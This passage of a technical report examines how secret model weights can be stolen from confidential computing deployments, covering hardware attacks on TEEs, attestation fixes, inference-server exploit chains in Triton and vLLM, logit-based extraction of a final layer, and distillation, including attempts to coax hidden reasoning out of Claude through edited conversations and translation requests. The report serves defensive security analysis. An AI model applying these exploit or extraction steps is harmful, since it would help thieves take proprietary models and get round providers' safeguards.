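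Goodin considers it unclear whether a government could force a cloud provider to attack its own protected machines. The Ritual employee speculates in the post that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of their chips, which a government could also demand, but offers no evidence that the companies keep them.

### What updates can and cannot repair

Firmware updates work against many software attacks. Shen and Qin list several recent ones, including StackWarp (2026), which interferes with a confidential VM through a flaw in how two threads share a processor core. AMD fixed these with new firmware and microcode with higher version numbers. As with a flawed container image, the fix protects a weight owner only after the broker's policy stops accepting the old version.

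The memory encryption is built into the silicon. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated no microcode update can change it, and they expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Recent Xeon processors have an integrity mode that Intel recommends as a defense against Battering RAM's manipulation of addresses. This mode is unlikely to stop TEE.fail, which reads the ciphertext without altering memory.

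Programs can protect some of their own data. Goodin describes a proposal to put a 64-bit counter with a random starting value next to every 64 bits of data. Each 128-bit block then looks different whenever the program writes it, even if the data has not changed. This doubles the memory the data occupies, which is trivial for a key of a few dozen bytes, but a two-terabyte model would need four terabytes.

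Intel told Goodin that full protection against physical attacks would add significantly to the cost of running its servers, and that it is still looking for an acceptable balance. Until hardware with that protection exists, owners have to find out who has physical access to the machine.

### Proving whose machine it is

An ordinary attestation report identifies the software and the make of processor but not the building or its owner. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind TEE.fail, told Goodin that a user cannot tell a reputable facility from "an attacker's basement".

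*TEE Anchor* (September 2026) adds the missing information with a certificate:

1. An organisation reads the unique chip ID of each of its processors from evidence signed by the manufacturer.
2. It signs a certificate containing that ID and publishes it.
3. A verifier checks the machine's attestation report as usual.
4. The verifier then compares the chip ID in the evidence with the one in the certificate, and rejects the machine if they differ.

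Requiring a certificate signed by the organisation for each chip stops an outsider even if they have a stolen attestation key. The manufacturer's certificate ties each key to the chip it came from, so a report forged with a key from the attacker's machine identifies a chip for which the organisation never signed a certificate.

The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests with Intel processors. Older proposals that rely on a TPM take roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds just to get a signed statement from it. The prototype also supports AMD and Arm, but the Arm tests ran on an emulator because no suitable hardware was available.

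*TEE Anchor* compares itself with several other ways of vouching for a machine:

| Method | Who vouches | Processors |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's cloud key (VLEK) | Cloud providers registered with AMD | AMD |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | Any owner | Intel |
| Proof of Cloud | A group of organisations that verifies machines' locations | Not tied to one maker |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD, Arm |

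Earlier in 2026, the Ritual employee complained in the post that Intel had not released the tools for its method. Intel has since included them in its attestation software, according to *TEE Anchor*. Intel's method has one advantage over TEE Anchor because it uses an identifier that changes when the owner resets the machine, as the post explains. If someone stole a key from a server before the current owner bought it, a reset makes that key useless. *TEE Anchor* leaves resettable identifiers to future work.

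The post found that an attestation report from one of Google's ordinary Intel confidential VMs carried no signature from Google, so anyone could download Google's published firmware, run it at home on a suitable server, and get a report that looked the same. Google's Confidential Space, Microsoft's Azure and AWS's Nitro Enclaves each add a signature from the provider. Google was reportedly working on linking the Intel reports to its own machines.

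All these methods show who manages a machine, and the verifier still has to trust that organisation. The threat model in *TEE Anchor* excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. If the organisation is the operator that the weight owner distrusts, its certificate adds nothing. The method suits an owner who trusts a particular data centre and wants to be sure that the weights go there, but it does not make a customer's server room safe.

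BadFuse weakens the scheme further. *TEE Anchor* assumes that taking keys from a guarded machine requires physical access, but Shen and Qin did it through software. An intruder who controls a trusted company's Milan server could extract the seed remotely and then forge attestation reports that carry a properly certified chip ID.

A weight owner can apply the same idea without a new standard by listing the individual chips that may receive the key. Chuang and colleagues suggest such a list, and Secret Network adopted a similar one for its machines after WireTap. According to the Ritual employee's post, every network that published a response either already restricted who could join or began to do so. A list is practical for an owner with a few dozen known servers, but harder to maintain in a cloud that assigns machines automatically.

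If several operators serve the model, a client who suspects substitution could send them all the same prompt and compare the answers, provided the model gives repeatable output. One honest operator might be enough to reveal a swapped model. But each additional operator is also another place from which the owner's whole model can leak.

### Hiding the layout of the weights in GPU memory

Jain and colleagues try to make stolen memory less useful. Inference servers normally load weights into large continuous stretches of GPU memory and read them in a predictable order. Someone with a raw copy of that memory can therefore work out where each layer begins and what shape it has. CloakLM, their software, disturbs this order in three ways:

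- It shapes the traffic between processor and GPU, which leaves an eavesdropper less capacity to copy data out.
- It shuffles the weights within and between layers.
- It scatters the physical blocks of memory that hold them.

The server keeps a map of where everything is, so it can still find each weight. CloakLM works with vLLM and needs no new hardware. Jain and colleagues report speeds close to normal in tests with Llama and Qwen models.

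CloakLM describes its aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". The weights remain unencrypted, and a thief who obtains the map can put them back in order. CloakLM therefore assumes that the attacker cannot read the map, change the inference program, or take over the server's operating system or hypervisor. On an ordinary rented machine the operator controls the hypervisor, so CloakLM would not stop the operator, whom the weight gate is meant to guard against.

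CloakLM could be more useful inside a confidential VM, where the hypervisor cannot read the map from the VM's memory. An attacker who probed a protected GPU would then find the weights scrambled. But a GPU has to translate addresses itself, and a complete copy of its memory may include the tables it uses for that. CloakLM also does not protect against a forged attestation report, because the attacker then receives the key to the original, unscrambled files.

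## Extraction through the served software and its outputs

Even if the hardware resists every attack and every hash matches, an attacker may still be able to extract the model through the inference server, which needs the weights unencrypted and exchanges data with the outside world. An attacker who finds a bug in the server may be able to run code that reads the weights and copies them exactly. Someone who can only send prompts may be able to calculate a small part of the model from the answers, or use the answers to train an imitation.

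### A valid report from a vulnerable server

NVIDIA's threat model excludes "vulnerable inference code inside the confidential pod". Anyone who takes over the server can copy the weights from inside the VM. The attestation report stays valid, as it does with any bug in measured code.

In 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a way to take over Triton, NVIDIA's own open-source inference server. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes the steps:

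1. The attacker sends a very large request. Triton returns an error message that includes the name of a private region of its memory.
2. Triton lets clients name a memory region for their inputs and outputs, but does not check that the region is theirs. The attacker gives the leaked name.
3. Ordinary requests now read and write the server's internal data, which the attacker can corrupt in order to run their own code.

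The attacker needs no password, and Wiz lists theft of the model among the possible results.

*CVE-2026-22778*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a similar chain of flaws in vLLM, the server that Tinfoil uses. The attacker sends a broken image, and the error message reveals a memory address. Operating systems place programs at random addresses so that attackers cannot predict them, but this leak cuts the possibilities from 4 billion to about eight. A second flaw, in the software that decodes JPEG 2000 images, then lets the attacker run code. A wrong guess may crash the server, but an operator who wants the weights can restart it and try again.

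Both chains began with an error message that exposed too much information to the client. An image that returns only a generic error would have blocked that first step.

### Connections that only look internal

A large inference server consists of several processes that send each other messages. Lumelsky (2025), in *ShadowMQ*, traced one messaging flaw through vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Meta's Llama Stack and Modular's Max Server. All five accepted messages without checking the sender and decoded them with pickle, a Python format that can run code as it loads. Developers had copied the pattern from one project to another, and the vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM". By November 2025 most of the projects had fixed the flaw, but SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research server Sarathi-Serve remained vulnerable.

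Lumelsky found thousands of such connections open to the internet and advises operators to restrict access to them. Restricting access helps against outsiders but not against the operator of a confidential VM, who runs the network between the machines. If a model is spread over several VMs, the messages between them cross that network, so the software inside the VMs has to authenticate and encrypt them.

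The same reasoning applies to LMCache, an add-on for vLLM that stores intermediate results for reuse. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported in October that anyone could run code on LMCache's multiprocess server if the server listened on an address that other machines could reach. No fix existed at the time.

The VM also opens its own connections, for example to look up network names or to fetch the model key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an attacker on the host can impersonate the server at the other end and send replies that exploit bugs in the client software. So even a VM that accepts no prompts from the operator has to handle data from the operator safely.

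### Code that comes with the model

A downloaded model can include Python code as well as weights. NVD's *CVE-2026-22807* describes versions of vLLM that ran such code while loading a model, without checking whether the user had allowed it. The code ran before the server accepted any requests.

A weight gate blocks this attack if its hash covers every file, as it does when dm-verity protects the whole filesystem. If the gate hashes only the files that contain the weights, the operator could edit the settings file that names the code to load and add a program that copies the weights out. The unchanged weights would still pass the gate, and vLLM would run the operator's program inside the attested VM.

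vLLM has a setting that forbids code from the model, and a reviewer might look for it in the attested start-up command. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*, two files in vLLM ignored that setting in versions before 0.18.0. The configuration would have looked safe to anyone who read it without also reading the code.

NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) concerns a security check in vLLM that is written as an assertion, which Python skips in its optimised mode. If the execution policy lets the operator set environment variables, the operator can use one to turn that mode on and disable the check without changing the image. To exploit this, they would still need to get a malicious model past the weight gate.

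### Pinning an image against patching it

The history of vLLM is less encouraging than Pattern Labs and Anthropic's suggestion that a well-designed loader might not need frequent changes. By late June 2026, an image containing version 0.14.0 would have needed replacing with 0.14.1 to fix the broken-image attack, with 0.18.0 to enforce the setting against model code, and with 0.22.0 to repair the skipped check. A particular deployment might not have been exposed to all three flaws, but somebody would have had to check each time.

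Each new image needs a review, and clients and the key broker must then switch to its measurement. Until they do, the owner must either shut the server down or leave it running with a publicly known flaw. Skipping the review would save time but give up the assurance that the pinned digest was meant to provide.

A patch may also miss part of the problem. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944*, apparently a second entry for the ignored setting, attributes that flaw to an incomplete fix of earlier ones, including the one that ran code at start-up. An owner who promptly reviewed and approved version 0.14.1 would also have approved the remaining flaw.

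Downstream products take longer to patch. The broken-image flaw entered the database on February 2, 2026, and Red Hat was still adding security notices to the entry on June 29, including one for another version of its inference server. NVIDIA patched Triton 81 days after Wiz's private report.

An owner can reduce the number of urgent updates by putting less in the container image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty base image, adding only the libraries the server needs and auditing them. If the model handles only text, the owner can leave out the image decoders, which removes the code that the broken-image attack exploits. Alternatively, the decoders could run in a separate process that has no access to the weights.

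### Calculating weights from the answers

An attacker who finds no bug can still study what the server returns. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of commercial models this way. That layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. Write g for the h numbers that reach the layer, and W for its weights, a table with h columns and one row for each of the l tokens. The list of scores is then

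z = W g

GPT-4 had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, whereas h is typically several thousand. The model therefore calculates all 100,000 scores from far fewer numbers, and the attack exploits the resulting pattern:

1. The attacker sends more than h different prompts and collects the full list of scores for each.
2. They put the lists side by side in a table, Q. Since every list is W times some g, Q = W H, where the columns of H are the values of g.
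3. They count how many of the lists are independent, meaning that no combination of the others produces them. The count stops rising at h, which reveals the width of the model.
4. They factor Q with a standard method, singular value decomposition. This yields W G, where G is an unknown table of h × h numbers.

The answers can't reveal W exactly, because the earlier layers could offset certain changes to it, such as a rotation, and leave every answer the same.

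No commercial provider returned the full list of scores. But OpenAI's API, for example, returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let users add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias, B, to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside R, the model's own first choice. If y is a token's reported log-probability, the difference between the scores of token i and R is

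zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Repeating this for the whole vocabulary takes about 25,000 queries per prompt for a model with 100,000 tokens. The queries were cheap, however:

| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

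OpenAI gave permission and confirmed the results. To protect the GPT-3.5 models' weights, Carlini and colleagues did not extract the layer from them.

OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Refusing requests that use both the bias and the log-probabilities makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Hiding the log-probabilities does not prevent it, because an attacker can adjust the bias until the model outputs a different token and infer the scores from that. The best version of this method needed 3.7 queries per score and recovered each score to 18 bits of precision. Replacing the bias with a list of forbidden tokens would stop the attack.

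The attack recovers only a small part of the model. In the 65-billion-weight version of LLaMA, one of the open models used as a test, the last layer has 8,192 × 32,000 weights. That is about 262 million, or 0.4% of the total, and the attacker knows them only up to the unknown table G. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to reach the next layer, because the steps between layers are non-linear and the simple algebra no longer works. Earlier attacks recovered whole networks almost exactly, but only small ones of a simpler type.

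Later successful attacks on language models have mostly produced a model that behaves like the original but has different weights. For example, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites work that reproduced performance similar to GPT-3.5's with few resources.

A weight owner who sends a model to someone else's machine has to build the providers' precautions into the container image, because the operator can otherwise send queries as fast as the hardware allows, with no rate limit and no bill. A reviewer should therefore check whether the attested server accepts a logit bias or returns log-probabilities.

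### Training an imitation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do it without permission, and the weight gate does not prevent this because the competitor never handles the original weights. The imitation has its own hash, and its maker could serve it from an attested machine with a valid report.

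Some products must return rich data to be useful, and imitators can train on that data. An embedding model, for example, turns text into a list of numbers for use in search, and the customer needs the whole list. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes small open models that learned to mimic commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere at low cost. One student model learned from both companies' models at once.

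Anthropic has published evidence of distillation on a much larger scale. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company now attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. These peaked at nearly 3 million a day, from more than 3,500 accounts.

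Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind its figures. But its threat report of September 10, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), suggests that distillers seek out the strongest models. The only misuse case in the report that involved Claude's Fable or Mythos models was distillation.

Distillers particularly want the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Anthropic tested how much this reasoning helps by training imitations on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. The Chinese news article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by 许, reports that an imitation trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries of it scored 71.8%. Giving only summaries therefore made the imitation worse but still left a capable model.

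许 describes how Anthropic now protects the reasoning:

- New API accounts can't edit the earlier part of a conversation, which distillers had done in order to coax out the hidden text.
- A classifier blocks attempts to extract it, such as a request to translate the earlier reasoning into another language. It wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests.
- Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and have to pay for blocked requests.
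- Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue from trillions of tokens that distillers would have paid for. In October, its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated the resulting reduction in harvested data at around 90 to 99 percent. It called this early evidence, and the estimate can hardly include distillers that the company has not noticed.

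OpenAI reports a similar improvement. In its own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026). O’Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong. The objection is stronger for a company that runs agents unattended than for someone who asks occasional questions.

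Only some of these defences would work in an attested image. The owner can include the classifier and hide the reasoning, and the measurement then covers both. Banning accounts is harder because someone has to notice patterns across many users, while an attested service is supposed to keep prompts from both the operator and the weight owner. Carlini and colleagues describe the same conflict in their setting, where catching an attacker with many accounts requires pooling all users' queries, which reduces their privacy. The problem is worse on a customer's own premises, since the customer may be the distiller.

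### What the image can restrict

Owners often remove the shell, the program that runs typed commands, along with other administrative tools, which leaves an intruder fewer ready-made programs to use. But the Triton and vLLM flaws let an attacker run their own code, which doesn't need a shell to read the weights. An image with vLLM also has to include Python, which can do most of what a shell does.

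Blocking outbound connections is a stronger defence. The server has little reason to open new ones after it has loaded the weights, so the image can forbid them. An intruder then cannot simply upload the weights to another computer.

This rule restrains the operator only if the VM enforces it. NVIDIA's architecture gives the customer control over outgoing traffic, and the platform operator runs the network. Those controls can stop an outside intruder, but a weight owner can't rely on them if the customer or the operator is the likely thief. AWS Nitro Enclaves can communicate only with their host, where a proxy forwards traffic to a list of approved destinations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the list may be too permissive or out of date. An operator who controls the host could presumably also bypass the proxy. The owner should therefore put a firewall in the measured image, outside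 the inference server's control. An attacker who also takes over the VM's operating system could still turn the firewall off.

Even a perfect firewall has to let the model's answers through, so an attacker who controls the server can encode the weights as text and return them in reply to their own prompts. The attested channel's encryption would then hide the stolen data from anyone watching the network.

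The image should therefore send out as little else as possible. It can return only text, with generic errors and no log-probabilities, and keep the contents of conversations out of the logs. NVIDIA's design does not prevent an application from logging prompts and answers, so keeping them out of the logs also depends on the code.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave as text

The size of the weights sets a limit on theft through the answers. A token chosen from a vocabulary of V tokens carries at most log₂ V bits, which is 16.6 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. At 17 bits per token, the attacker needs at least

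8 × 10¹² / 17 ≈ 470 billion tokens

A large service that generates a million tokens a second would take 5.4 days to send that many. A single machine that generates 10,000 a second would take about 18 months.

The calculation assumes that the attacker controls every token the server sends, to every user, which makes it a best case for the thief. But it also assumes that nothing except tokens leaves the machine and that the attacker wants all 8 trillion bits. Relaxing either of these makes the theft faster:

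| What the attacker sends | Tokens needed | Time at a million tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB of weights, as text | 470 billion | 5.4 days |
| The same model compressed to a quarter of its size | 118 billion | 1.4 days |
| 1 TB, with five 32-bit log-probabilities beside each token | 45 billion | 12.6 hours |

Weights stored at 16 bits each can realistically be compressed to a quarter of their size, because many operators already run models at 4 bits. The Cambridge prototype did so and lost some accuracy, which a thief might accept. If the owner made the secret model by adjusting a public one, the thief needs only the differences, which may be much smaller than the full weights.

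Data can also leave through channels not usually counted as output. A compromised server could encode data in the delays between tokens, or send it in place of the random numbers that encryption protocols transmit unencrypted. If the model produces images, a million one-megabyte images are enough to carry the whole terabyte.

The owner can use the bound as a defence by capping total output. Pattern Labs and Anthropic restrict where the protected program may send data but do not propose limiting how much it sends. A cap could be very effective on a lightly used machine. At a billion tokens a month, the full terabyte would take 39 years to leave as text, and the compressed version almost ten. A busy public service can't use a cap this way because its legitimate answers exceed the bound within days or months.

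The counter must be in a part of the image that a compromised inference server cannot alter. It must also survive restarts, so that the operator cannot reset it by rebooting the VM, and cover every copy of the server the operator starts. The key broker could keep the count by releasing the key for a fixed number of tokens and requiring each server to report back before granting it more.

Such a cap would do little against distillation. An operator limited to a billion tokens a month could still collect a million answers of 1,000 tokens each month, or 12 million a year. That is not far short of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three companies together.
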